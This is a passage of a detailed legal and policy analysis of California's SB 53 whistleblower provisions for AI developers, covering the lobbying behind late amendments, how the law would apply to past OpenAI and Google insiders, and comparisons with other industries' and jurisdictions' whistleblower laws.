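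The same analysis reproduces a joint letter in which the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet objected to several parts of the bill, including its focus on large developers and its penalties. On whistleblowers, the groups argued that SB 53 rewrote the law for a single industry, which would set a poor precedent and cause confusion elsewhere. They considered existing law sufficient, citing the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act and a section of the Labor Code that protects workers who report unsafe working conditions. They also complained that the bill's terms for danger were too subjective for anybody to know when a report was protected.

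The argument that existing law is adequate is weak. A rule about unsafe working conditions would not obviously help an engineer who warns that a model could help terrorists build a weapon, and Sarbanes-Oxley is mainly about corporate fraud. The letter also cites federal protection for reports of "substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety" as part of an adequate system, yet objects that almost the same phrase in SB 53 is vague.

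The objection to singling out one industry is stronger, because a chemical company employee who warns of a danger that breaks no law may deserve protection just as much. But lawmakers could answer it by protecting such warnings in every industry. The business groups instead wanted protection tied to illegal conduct.

SB 53 still protects some warnings about lawful dangers, despite the letter's objections. The portions of the letter that the committee printed contain no request to remove contractors or to protect fewer employees, though the groups may have made one elsewhere. They were writing about the 5 September version, so they had no reason to ask for changes that Wiener had already made. They thanked him for "improvements made to the bill over the last several weeks", without saying whether these included the whistleblower changes.

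Another trade group, the Chamber of Progress, had complained earlier about whistleblowers' discretion. In a letter quoted by the Office of Senate Floor Analyses, it wrote that the definition of catastrophic risk left "room for subjective interpretation by whistleblowers or regulators". It also criticised a test based on a $100 million training cost. The bill had dropped that test by July, so the group probably wrote the letter well before the September amendments.

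The amendments did not satisfy these opponents. At the September hearing, according to CalMatters, the California Chamber of Commerce's representative thanked Wiener for his work but said the group would still oppose the bill unless he amended it further. TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association took the same position.

Winshell's article in the San Francisco Public Press placed the changes in a wider pattern of lobbying. It quoted David Evan Harris, a former Meta researcher who has advised lawmakers. Harris told a US Senate hearing in September 2024 that tech lobbyists in California could turn well-intended language into "something that is meaningless" at the last moment. Wiener had not yet introduced SB 53, so the testimony makes Winshell's account more plausible but is not evidence of what happened to this bill.

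### Trade secrets and Anthropic's role

In their letter, the business groups object to the kinds of report that SB 53 protects, not to the number of people it covers. Sunny Gandhi, whose group, Encode, co-sponsored the bill, gave a clearer explanation of why fewer workers qualify. He told the San Francisco Public Press that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team to consider the damage to their business and public image if protected insiders revealed proprietary information. Encode itself worried about unfair use of the protections, which suggests that at least one of the bill's sponsors accepted the limit as a reasonable compromise.

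Gandhi is a useful witness because he supported the bill and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the industry's influence on it. But he had a reason to present the compromise as sensible, and he did not name any company or claim that one had proposed the wording.

Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, named some of the participants, telling the San Francisco Public Press that Anthropic had provided "technical assistance" and that Wiener had held discussions with TechNet. "Technical assistance" might mean explaining how developers test their models or suggesting amendments. According to a Politico report cited by the newspaper, Wiener wrote to several AI companies in the summer asking for "feedback and suggestions to improve this bill".

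Anthropic later supported the bill, and a lobbyist from Niemela Pappas & Associates spoke for the company at the September hearing. In a letter reproduced by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic praised the bill's "clear whistleblower protections". The letter also mentions confidential summaries of internal risk assessments, which were not in the July version, so Anthropic was endorsing the later text. The company therefore found the narrower protections acceptable, but its support does not show that it asked for them.

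### The governor's office

In his December article, Winshell attributed the amendments to bargaining with "industry stakeholders". The people who worked on the bill described a wider negotiation. Wiener told the September hearing that he had "worked intensively with stakeholders including the administration", according to CalMatters. Adam Billen of Encode testified that the final amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and stakeholders. Mebust told the San Francisco Public Press that the discussions had involved the governor's office, companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics.

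Winshell reported Mebust's account in his earlier article, but his December article left the governor's office out of its description of the negotiations. The omission matters because Newsom could veto the bill. He had vetoed Wiener's previous one, so Wiener had good reason to accept changes that the governor's staff wanted, even if no legislator was asking for them. But Wiener, Billen and Mebust did not say what the administration had requested, and it may have had no view on whistleblowers.

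Billen also said that the amendments brought the bill closer to the Working Group's recommendations, but that is hard to apply to the whistleblower changes. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted a passage from the Working Group's report that suggests protecting reports about a "broader range" of activities than violations of law. SB 53 partly follows this advice, but the passage does not support protecting only safety staff.

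### The supporters who objected

The Signals Network and Oakland Privacy supported an early draft, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection still listed both as supporters on 11 September. But staff warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions, because the amendments had gone into print late the week before. The list is therefore poor evidence that either group accepted the final wording.

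Margaux Ewen of The Signals Network later wrote to the San Francisco Public Press that the narrower definition of a whistleblower threatened transparency and accountability in a booming industry that already had little regulation. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy told the outlet that if SB 53 turned out to be California's only AI safety law, it would be "nowhere near good enough".

### Wiener's answers and the records request

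Winshell asked Wiener about the amendments on 17 September, four days after the final vote. Wiener said he could not recall many details after the end-of-session rush, according to the San Francisco Public Press. He had described several other changes to the committee six days earlier, but he may have been speaking from prepared notes. When the newspaper asked his staff why the amendments had been made and who had taken part, a spokesperson said they were "unable to answer these questions".

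The newspaper then repeatedly emailed Wiener's chief of staff, his legislative director and Mebust to ask who had made the changes and why, but none of them responded. Wiener said at a press event on 10 November that he had no plans to update the law.

The Legislature does not publish online records of who changes a bill, so the San Francisco Public Press requested documents that might show who had influenced this one. The Senate Rules Committee supplied an archive of letters that dozens of organisations and companies had sent to other committees. In them, opponents strongly objected to the early whistleblower provisions.

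The committee released no direct communications with Wiener or his staff. It cited a legal exemption, which the newspaper did not name, that allows the Senate to withhold such records but does not require it to.

The archive contains what organisations were willing to tell a committee formally. They could just as easily have emailed or met with Wiener's staff to ask that the bill protect fewer employees, and the newspaper had no access to such emails or meetings.

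Wiener accepted the changes, telling the September hearing that he "took a series of amendments on the floor". It is unclear who first proposed limiting protection to certain employees. A company or the governor's office may have asked for the limit. But the bill had used the phrase "assessing, managing, or addressing" as a test for contractors since March, so Wiener's staff could have applied it to employees without text from outside.

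## Whether insiders who spoke out earlier would have been protected

Winshell argued in the San Francisco Public Press that SB 53 would have left many earlier insiders unprotected, either because of their jobs or because they caught a problem before it did harm. His main examples are William Saunders and Margaret Mitchell. He is largely right that SB 53 would not have protected them, but his two reasons explain little of why. Both became well known by speaking in public, and SB 53 does not protect people who do that. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom the article does not discuss, would have had a much better claim because he first raised his concerns inside OpenAI.

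This section applies SB 53 to these cases as if it had already been in force and each employer had been a large frontier developer. No court appears to have ruled on similar facts, so the conclusions are based on the law's text, and a judge might disagree with them. A dismissal that SB 53 allows may still break another law.

### William Saunders and the "Right to Warn" letter

Saunders worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, first on the Alignment team and then on its successor, the Superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI systems more capable than themselves. Writing as William_S on the forum LessWrong, he said that he had managed four people who tried to understand how language models work internally, and that he resigned on 15 February 2024.

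His best-known warnings came after he left. On 4 June 2024 he and 12 others published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They asked AI companies to stop using agreements that ban criticism about risk, and to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also wanted staff to be free to raise concerns in public as long as they protected trade secrets, and to publish confidential information about risks if other routes had failed.

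The San Francisco Public Press incorrectly described the other 12 signatories as former employees. Four signatories still worked at OpenAI, all of whom signed anonymously, and one still worked at Google DeepMind. The letter criticises AI companies in general without accusing any one of them, although the Public Press wrote that it exposed a culture of recklessness at OpenAI.

SB 53 would not have stopped the companies from firing those five for signing. The law protects only warnings of a specific danger, and this letter described the risks of AI in general. An open letter also does not go to a recipient the law permits. The five would still have been unprotected if they had all worked on safety and a disaster had already happened, so neither of Winshell's reasons explains their lack of protection.

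Saunders (2024) was more specific in *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, presented to a US Senate subcommittee on 17 September 2024. He described long periods when security flaws would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal OpenAI's most advanced systems, including GPT-4. He also warned that OpenAI put fast releases ahead of rigorous testing and might miss dangerous abilities in future models.

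He would probably have been a covered employee at OpenAI. Two of the four types of critical safety incident are loss of control and deception by a model, and his team worked on ways to prevent both. But OpenAI could have argued that he was researching future systems and wasn't responsible for the safety of any existing model.

His position after he resigned is much less certain, because SB 53 doesn't say whether it still covers former employees. OpenAI could no longer fire or demote him, but it could sue him or threaten his equity. He could argue that the act lets a "covered employee" ask a court for an injunction against retaliation, and someone fired in retaliation is a former employee by the time she goes to court, so the term must include at least some people who have left. That argument works best for people who made their reports before leaving.

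The danger he described may not have qualified either. He told the senators that OpenAI's newest system, released days earlier, was the first to show steps toward biological weapons risk. If so, someone who stole GPT-4 probably could not have used it to get the expert-level help with a biological weapon that the definition of catastrophic risk requires. He would have had a stronger case if OpenAI had broken a promise in its published safety framework to safeguard its models' weights. Even then, it is unclear whether a Senate subcommittee counts as a federal authority.

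Saunders would have been safer calling the Attorney General while he still worked at OpenAI. Hendrix's *Transcript* (2024) records him saying at the hearing that employees need to know whom they can talk to, and need protection when they suspect harm or risk to society as well as a violation of law. SB 53 partly meets both requests, but only for covered employees and catastrophic dangers.

### Margaret Mitchell at Google

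Mitchell, a staff research scientist at Google, led its Ethical AI team with Timnit Gebru. Her work there included model cards, which document what a model is for and how well it performs for different groups of people. She and Gebru called for more diversity among Google's researchers, and Capacity Media reported that they raised concerns that the company was starting to censor papers critical of its products.

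Gebru left Google in late 2020 during a dispute over a paper that raised ethical concerns about AI systems. She said Google had fired her, while Google said she had resigned, according to Fortune (2021). In January 2021 Mitchell criticised Google on Twitter for its handling of the matter. Google locked Mitchell out of its network that month and fired her on 19 February.

Mitchell and Google gave different reasons for her firing. Mitchell believed Google was punishing her team for its distress over Gebru's dismissal, according to Bloomberg News' *Google fires researcher Meg Mitchell, escalating AI saga* (2021). Google accused her of breaking its code of conduct and security policies, including by removing confidential documents and other employees' private data, according to its statement in Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021). Winshell wrote that Google fired her after she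 protested Gebru's dismissal, but left out the company's explanation.

SB 53 would very probably not have protected her. Her job concerned fairness and ethics rather than critical safety incidents, so Winshell is right that her role would have excluded her. But a covered employee who made the same complaints would have been no better protected, because bias, the treatment of Black employees and the censorship of research are not catastrophic risks. She did not speak too early, since she was complaining about things she believed were already happening. The San Francisco Public Press also mentions Meta whistleblowers, who accused the company of profiting from political propaganda and courting the Chinese government. SB 53 does not cover those subjects, whoever reports them.

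Section 1102.5, which already applied to every employee in 2021, may have given Mitchell some protection. Racial discrimination at work is illegal, so the section could have covered any complaint she made to her managers about it, though not her posts on Twitter.

Employers could make an accusation like Google's about documents against covered employees too. SB 53 protects them when they disclose information to a permitted recipient, but it doesn't mention copying files to use as evidence. If a safety researcher moved confidential documents to a private account before calling the Attorney General, her employer could argue that it would have fired her for that alone.

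### Leopold Aschenbrenner's security memo

Aschenbrenner was on OpenAI's original Superalignment team. He was looking for a successor to reinforcement learning from human feedback. That method trains models on people's ratings of their answers, and it may fail once people can no longer judge those answers. He described his dismissal in *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, a podcast interview with Patel.

By his account, he wrote a memo in 2023 calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or important algorithmic secrets. He showed it to a few colleagues and a couple of leaders, most of whom found it helpful. After a major security incident a few weeks later, he also sent it to a couple of board members. Human resources then gave him an official warning for sending it to the board members.

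OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in 2024 and told employees that he had leaked information. He said the supposed leak was an old brainstorming document on safety and security, which he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback after removing a sensitive detail. When he pressed OpenAI to identify the confidential part, it cited a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028. He also said OpenAI told him that the earlier warning over the memo was why it was firing him instead of warning him again. Most of this is only his account, because OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment for Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*.

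Aschenbrenner would probably have been a covered employee for the same reason as Saunders. Security was not his job, but that shouldn't matter, because SB 53 does not require an employee's report to concern the kind of incident the employee works on.

It is harder to say whether he could have reported this subject as a danger. He would have needed reasonable cause to believe that the theft of OpenAI's models could lead to one of the kinds of catastrophe the law lists. A cyberattack in which foreign hackers directed a stolen model at every step would not count. The theft of algorithmic secrets fits the definition even less well, because the danger would come from a model that someone else built.

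The memo might more easily have qualified as a report of a violation. If OpenAI had published the safety framework that SB 53 now requires, and the memo showed that the company wasn't following the part on protecting model weights, Aschenbrenner would have been reporting a breach of the law. He also said that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly called security their top priority without investing in it. SB 53's ban on misleading statements isn't limited to public ones, but such a vague assurance would be hard to prove false.

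His protection could have depended on whom he told. The leaders who had authority over him were permitted recipients, but on his account OpenAI punished him for going to the board. SB 53 does not list directors as recipients, so he would have had to argue that they were people "with authority over" him, although an individual director may have no power to give an employee orders. He would have had a good argument, since the act requires large developers to share anonymous reports with their directors every quarter, and it would be odd for an employee to lose protection by telling the same directors in person.

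If he had won on these points, his evidence of retaliation would have been unusually strong. OpenAI would have needed clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired him for the leak alone, but it had told him that it would only have warned him if not for the earlier warning. SB 53 would not have stopped OpenAI from disciplining him for sharing the brainstorming document, however, because the three outside researchers were not permitted recipients.

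### A red-teamer and a sales employee

Two invented cases show how much depends on a person's employment status and on whether the company has broken a law.

If a freelance red-teamer found that an unreleased model gives expert-level help in making a chemical weapon, and the developer cancelled her contract after she told the Attorney General, SB 53 wouldn't protect her because she isn't an employee. This is true even though her work is assessing catastrophic risks and the law permits reports of them to the Attorney General.

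A sales employee at the same company reads on its website that an outside laboratory tested the model and found no weapons risk. He then sees emails showing that the laboratory never received the model. He tells the Attorney General, and the company fires him. Section 1102.5 protects him even though he isn't a covered employee, because SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. He doesn't have to know whether the model is dangerous, and he needs only reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, so he may be protected even if it made an honest mistake that the act excuses.

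| Case | Covered employee? | Reportable subject? | Permitted recipient? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders, in the open letter and Senate testimony | Probably while at OpenAI, uncertain afterwards | Letter: no. Testimony: uncertain | Letter: no. Testimony: uncertain | Letter not protected, testimony doubtful |
| Mitchell, in her public criticism of Google | Probably not | No | No | Not protected |
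| Aschenbrenner, in his security memo | Probably | Uncertain, but stronger if OpenAI broke a published commitment | Leaders: yes. Board members: probably | A reasonable claim |
| Freelance red-teamer who reports weapons assistance to the Attorney General | No | Yes, as a danger | Yes | Not protected |
| Sales employee who reports a false safety statement to the Attorney General | No | Yes, as a violation | Yes | Protected by Section 1102.5 |

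The late amendments to SB 53 matter most for the red-teamer, whom the July draft would have protected. They would also have weakened Aschenbrenner's case, because the July draft counted cyberattacks that a model only assisted. They make no difference to Mitchell, because the July draft, like the final law, covered only catastrophic risks and breaches of the act.

Helen Toner, another witness at the Senate hearing, is a better example of Winshell's criticism than Mitchell is. She served on OpenAI's non-profit board from 2021 to 2023, and the late amendments removed board members from the whistleblower section.

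### OpenAI's exit agreements

Saunders told the Senate that OpenAI had given every departing employee an agreement not to criticise the company. Anyone who refused to sign would lose all their equity, and those who signed could not tell anybody they had.

Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, had revealed the terms in May 2024. She reported that the agreement banned criticism for life and that former employees could lose their vested equity (equity they had already earned) if they refused to sign or broke the agreement (quoted in Willison, 2024). For many, that equity was probably worth millions of dollars. A termination letter gave departing staff 60 days to sign a release if they wanted to keep their vested units (quoted in mhlakhani, 2024). A California employment lawyer called such threats "egregious and unusual", according to Business Insider.

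OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised. In a statement reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that he hadn't known about it. Vox later found his signature on the April 2023 incorporation documents of the holding company that handles OpenAI's equity. OpenAI's chief strategy officer said the provision dated from 2019, according to Neowin's *OpenAI reportedly threatened ex-employees of their vested equity if they criticize publicly*.

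Winshell wrote in the San Francisco Public Press that SB 53 "says nothing about the equity clawbacks Saunders described". The act doesn't mention them by name, but its general rules cover some of what OpenAI's agreements did. A frontier developer may not make or enforce a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report, or retaliate against her for making one. If a safety researcher told the Attorney General about a catastrophic danger and her employer cancelled her vested equity in response, that would be retaliation.

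A company could argue that these rules don't apply to someone who signs after leaving, which the 60-day period allowed. A developer may not enforce an existing contract to block a covered employee's report of a catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53. For reports of other violations, the act expressly forbids only entering into such a contract, not enforcing an existing one. Employees who aren't covered would have to rely on Section 1102.5, which bans policies against reporting violations. An agreement that a company gives to everyone who leaves looks very much like a policy.

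Winshell's criticism is strongest on public speech. SB 53 does not stop a company from making former employees choose between keeping their vested equity and criticising it in the press, provided they can still report to the permitted recipients. Companies can also offer new compensation in exchange for silence. Aschenbrenner said OpenAI offered him equity worth nearly $1 million, although he had not worked there long enough for any to vest. He refused to sign. A developer could make the same offer today if the agreement allowed protected reports.

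## How the law compares with those of other industries and governments

Winshell wrote in the San Francisco Public Press that SB 53 was weaker "on every key measure" than the federal whistleblower laws for aviation, motor vehicles and railways. Those laws protect more kinds of worker, and none sets a minimum number of victims. In his comparison table, all three let any employee or contractor report "any safety hazard or law violation", but only part of the railway law is that broad. The aviation law covers only violations, so SB 53 is stronger for a covered employee who reports a danger that breaks no rule.

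| Law | Who has protection | What they may report | The newspaper's entry for what they may report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Employees of certified airlines and manufacturers, and of their contractors, subcontractors and suppliers | Actual or alleged violations of aviation safety law | Too broad |
| Motor vehicles | Employees of manufacturers, part suppliers and dealerships | Vehicle defects, failures to meet safety standards, and breaches of notification or reporting rules | Too broad, but close for dangers in the vehicle itself |
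| Railways | Employees of railway companies, and of their contractors and subcontractors when they report violations | Violations, and hazardous safety or security conditions | About right for railway companies' own employees |
| California health care | Patients, employees, medical staff and other health care workers | Suspected unsafe patient care or conditions | About right |

None of these four laws makes a worker wait until somebody has been hurt, so the newspaper's table is correct on that point.

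### Aviation, motor vehicles and railways

OSHA's *Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century* contains the aviation law. OSHA is the federal workplace safety agency, which handles retaliation complaints. Airlines, aircraft manufacturers, and their contractors and suppliers may not punish an employee for reporting a suspected violation to the employer or the federal government. An inspector at a parts supplier who is punished for reporting a falsified safety test therefore has a claim against the supplier. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) directs people who don't work for these companies to its ordinary safety hotline. SB 53 gives no similar protection to the staff of a firm that tests AI models.

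The aviation law's wording does not protect an engineer who believes that a wing design is dangerous even though it meets every rule. This gap may be small in practice, because aviation has detailed safety rules and a serious hazard will often break one. Frontier AI has far fewer rules. If California had copied the aviation law for AI, it would have added little to Section 1102.5 except protection for the staff of contractors and suppliers.

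Car workers can report more than AI workers can under SB 53. The whistleblower provisions of the Moving Ahead for Progress in the 21st Century Act (MAP-21), which OSHA enforces, allow an employee to report any motor vehicle defect to her employer or the Secretary of Transportation. A brake engineer can report a fault that has never caused a crash and might injure only one driver. But the provisions don't cover every safety hazard, and a dangerous machine on the assembly line would not qualify. They also don't mention contractors, so an engineer at a consultancy that supplies advice instead of parts may have no protection.

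OSHA's *Federal Railroad Safety Act (FRSA)* is closest to Winshell's description. A railway company may not punish an employee for reporting in good faith "a hazardous safety or security condition", whether or not the condition breaks a rule. The employee may also refuse to work in some cases of imminent danger. However, the clause on hazards binds only railway companies and their officers and employees, while contractors come under a separate clause about violations. A track-repair contractor's employee may therefore have no claim if she is fired for reporting a lawful hazard. OSHA's *Whistleblower Protection for Railroad Workers* similarly describes contractors' workers as protected when they report potential violations.

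All three federal laws give workers more help than SB 53 after a company retaliates. The worker complains to the Secretary of Labor, within 90 days in aviation and 180 days in the other two industries, and the department investigates. If it finds reasonable cause, it must order the employer to reinstate her, and the order stays in force while the employer contests it. A worker who wins is entitled to back pay and compensatory damages, neither of which appears in SB 53. Railway workers can also receive up to $250,000 in punitive damages. Unlike SB 53, the railway law provides lasting secrecy by forbidding the Secretaries of Transportation and Homeland Security to reveal an employee's name without her written consent, unless they refer the matter to the US Attorney General.

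On other measures, SB 53 is equal to or better than the three federal sections. The burden of proof is essentially the same under all four laws. Unlike SB 53, the federal sections don't require companies to run an anonymous internal channel or send monthly updates to the person who used it.

Winshell's claim about "every key measure" is therefore wrong, but the measures on which SB 53 is weaker are probably the more important ones. The law's anonymous channel and favourable burden of proof don't help an AI engineer who isn't a covered employee and wants to report a danger that breaks no law. A railway company's employee can report such a danger whatever her job is.

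### California's health care law

California's law on health facilities is a better comparison because it shows what the state was already willing to require of an industry. According to the text published by FindLaw, a health facility may not retaliate against a patient, employee, member of the medical staff or other health care worker for complaining to the facility, an accrediting body or any government entity. The complaint doesn't have to allege a violation of law or a threat to any particular number of people.

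The law also makes retaliation easier to prove and more expensive. If responsible staff knew about a worker's complaint and the facility punished her within 120 days, the law presumes retaliation unless the facility produces evidence to the contrary. The civil penalty can reach $25,000, compared with $10,000 under Section 1102.5, and a wilful violation is a crime with a further fine of up to $75,000. The worker is entitled to her legal costs, whereas SB 53 leaves legal fees to the court's discretion.

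The protection has limits that the newspaper's table leaves out. It does not apply to long-term care facilities, which have their own rules. In *Sharma v. Ventura County MC* (2025), a California appeals court rejected a doctor's claim because his concerns were either already well known to the hospital or unrelated to the quality or safety of patient care. The newspaper's entry also includes contractors, whom the statute does not name. A contract nurse should qualify as a health care worker, but a building contractor might not.

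This law weakens the argument that only specialists should be able to report a danger that breaks no rule, because California lets patients complain about unsafe care and most patients have no medical training. A supporter of SB 53's narrower approach could answer that a patient can see a dirty ward, while few people can judge whether a model might help somebody make a pathogen. That would be a better reason to exclude a developer's receptionist than to exclude an engineer who works on the model.

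### SB 1047

According to the San Francisco Public Press, SB 53 offers less protection "on every measure" than SB 1047, which was vetoed. The newspaper's table lists SB 1047 as covering any employee, contractor, adviser or board member who reports "any risk of serious harm".

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) was narrower than that. The version sent to Newsom protected all employees and corporate officers, but it covered contractors and unpaid advisers only if they were "involved with assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk. SB 53 now uses almost the same phrase to limit which employees qualify. SB 1047's definition did not list board members.

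SB 1047 also did not cover every serious harm. It protected an employee who reported a danger that broke no rule only if the danger involved "critical harm", which meant mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage from certain cyberattacks and crimes, or other harms of comparable severity. The bill did not define "mass casualties", so an employee who feared 30 casualties could not have been sure that it protected her. Two of SB 53's three exclusions, for publicly available information and for harm to which the model did not materially contribute, also come from SB 1047.

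| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Stronger for whistleblowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees who may report a lawful danger | All | Only covered employees | SB 1047 |
| Contractors and unpaid advisers | Those involved with the risk | None | SB 1047 |
| Number of victims | "Mass casualties", undefined | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | Unclear |
| Financial damage | At least $500 million | More than $1 billion | SB 1047 |
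| Cyberattacks that humans direct | Covered if the model gives precise instructions for attacking critical infrastructure | Not covered | SB 1047 |
| Recipients of a protected report | Attorney General and Labor Commissioner | Attorney General, federal authorities, managers and some colleagues | SB 53 |
| Burden of proof | Not in the whistleblower section | Moves to the company once the worker shows that her report contributed | SB 53 |
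| Worker's legal fees | Not in the whistleblower section | The court may award them | SB 53 |
| Anonymous internal channel | Open to employees of developers and their contractors | Open to covered employees of large developers | SB 1047 |

SB 53 improves on SB 1047 by protecting reports to a wider range of recipients. SB 1047 expressly banned retaliation only for reports made to the two state officials. Its clause on the internal channel referred to "protections against retaliation" for people who used the channel, but did not say what those protections were. A safety researcher who lost her job after telling her manager about a danger that broke no law would probably have a better claim under SB 53.

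SB 1047 would have allowed the Attorney General to publish a whistleblower's complaint, with sensitive parts removed, if that served the public interest, whereas SB 53 exempts reports from the public records law. SB 1047 would also have required developers to keep internal disclosures and responses for at least seven years, which could have helped a worker prove her case. SB 53's enacted section has no such rule in the copy on the legal research site Counsel Stack.

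Most workers would still have been better off under SB 1047. Most of a developer's employees are probably not covered employees under SB 53, so its better procedures don't help them when they report a danger that breaks no law.

### What the Working Group advised

Winshell also compared SB 53 with the Working Group's advice. He wrote in the San Francisco Public Press that the panel had recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties to ensure "stronger accountability benefits". However, the panel did not choose between broader and narrower coverage, and the sentence he quoted also discusses costs. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* calls the coverage of contractors "a central question". It explains that broader coverage may improve accountability but "also imposes greater cost", since developers might need additional reporting channels and legal frameworks.

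The panel was slightly firmer about what people should be able to report. It pointed out that a company might release a model without following its own safety policy and still break no law, and concluded that "policymakers may consider protections that cover a broader range of activities". This is much softer than the recommendation the newspaper's table attributes to the panel, which is "any safety risk". The panel deliberately left out enforcement and non-disclosure agreements, so its report cannot be used to judge SB 53's remedies.

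The panel observed that most existing whistleblower protections, especially in the private sector, cover all employees in an organisation. By that account, SB 53 is unusual in protecting only employees with certain responsibilities, though the panel never advised against this. Winshell could have made this more accurate criticism from the same pages.

Two legal researchers, Bullock and Arnold (2025), asked the panel for clearer advice in comments submitted that April, titled *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*. They objected that the draft seemed to protect reports of lawful risks only when a company had broken its own policy, and warned that this would discourage companies from adopting strong policies. They suggested the standard that already applies to federal employees, a reasonable belief in a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". The panel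 kept its example about company policy and did not add the federal standard.

SB 53 is closer to their suggestion than the panel's report was. It uses nearly the same phrase, although it requires the danger to result from a catastrophic risk. A covered employee doesn't have to show that the company broke a policy. The problem they identified remains for other employees, because what those employees may report still depends partly on what the company promised.

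Bullock and Arnold also asked the panel to mention Section 1102.5, because a new law that protected only reports of violations would largely duplicate it. The final report's whistleblower section does not mention Section 1102.5.

### Whether protecting reports of lawful dangers was new

Wiener told the San Francisco Public Press that SB 53 was the first law he knew of to protect people who report "a safety practice that may not violate the law". Winshell correctly answered that this was "hardly new". Besides the laws on railways and health facilities, Bullock and Arnold cited the federal law on government employees and an Illinois law that covers substantial and specific dangers to employees, public health or safety. Wiener's SB 1047 would also have protected reports of critical harm "even if the employer is not out of compliance with any law".

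SB 53 appears to be the first American law written specifically for AI developers that protects such reports, but some AI employees already had this protection under general laws, such as New York's.

### New York's route

New York passed a frontier AI law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that AI companies had been pushing for a bill closer to SB 53. Hochul signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

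The final text of New York's frontier AI law only partly supports the San Francisco Public Press's report that the bill's sponsors had resisted pressure to imitate California and had preserved stronger rules on accountability and liability. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amendments copied California's definition of catastrophic risk, removed yearly audits, and dropped a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York kept penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with California's 15 days.

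New York's RAISE Act does not have a whistleblower section like California's. An earlier version had one, which would have let workers ask a court for an injunction and required employers to post notices, according to Whistleblower Network News. Cooley lists its removal among the March changes, but legislators may have dropped it sooner, because Winshell wrote in December that New York would rely on its existing law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), published in January, also listed whistleblower protection as a difference between the two states.

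New York's existing whistleblower law, section 740 of the Labor Law, covers every industry. Until 2022, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips, a worker had to prove an actual violation of law that also created a substantial and specific danger to the public. Amendments lowered that standard on 26 January 2022. Under the current text, published by FindLaw, a worker need only reasonably believe that her employer's activity either breaks the law or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety".

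New York's section 740 covers workers in any job, as well as former employees and individual independent contractors with no employees. The danger they report does not have to come from a catastrophic risk. Suppose a product engineer in a developer's San Francisco office and another in its New York office learn that a new model can carry out a devastating cyberattack, although the company has broken no law. If both tell their managers and are fired, the New York engineer can sue under section 740, but SB 53 does not protect the San Francisco engineer because her job does not include responsibility for risk.

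A freelance red-teamer would also be better protected in New York. Employees of an outside testing firm might not be, because section 740 protects reports about a worker's own employer, and they would be reporting a danger posed by their employer's client.

New York's law is weaker in some ways. A worker must usually make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the employer a reasonable chance to fix the problem before going to a public body. SB 53 lets a covered employee go straight to the Attorney General. New York makes exceptions, including for an imminent and serious danger and for a supervisor who already knows and won't act. These exceptions would probably cover a researcher whose managers had decided to release a model despite her warning about nerve agents. But a worker who wrongly thinks an exception applies could lose her protection.

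An employer in New York can defend itself by showing that it acted for other reasons, and section 740 does not require clear and convincing evidence of this. A court may also order the worker to pay the employer's legal costs if her case had no basis in law or fact. But the law gives her two years to sue and expressly lists reinstatement, lost wages and, for wilful or malicious retaliation, punitive damages. It also names members of Congress among the public bodies that may receive a report, while SB 53 leaves open whether they may.

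New York left out California's section, so its safety staff do not get an anonymous internal reporting channel or a more favorable burden of proof, but other workers lost nothing by this. From January 2027, workers in New York will also be able to report breaches of the RAISE Act under section 740, because the act will be part of the law that section covers.

### The federal bill and the European Union

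Senator Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. As Luskin described it, the bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors across the AI sector who report a security vulnerability or violation in good faith. They would not have to prove that anyone broke the law, and the bill sets no minimum for deaths or financial damage. It would also override forced arbitration agreements, which SB 53 permits.

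This would fill most of the gaps in SB 53 for workers anywhere in the country, but Congress does not appear to have passed the bill as of early December 2026. Unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and a member will have to reintroduce it.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* noted that the European Union's AI Act builds on an existing directive that protects whistleblowers in many fields. The act also allows people to complain to a market surveillance authority about breaches of it. Under the act's original timetable, the directive was due to start covering reports of such breaches on 2 August 2026. The Institute for Law & AI pointed out that the directive, unlike SB 53, also protects whistleblowers' relatives.

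The European rules protect more people than SB 53 but, like Section 1102.5, they mainly cover reports of legal violations. Someone who reports a danger has to connect it to a violation, so the amount of protection depends on how many dangerous practices the AI Act forbids. An employee in California generally can't use the European rules against retaliation that takes place entirely in California.

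### Copies and amendments since 2025

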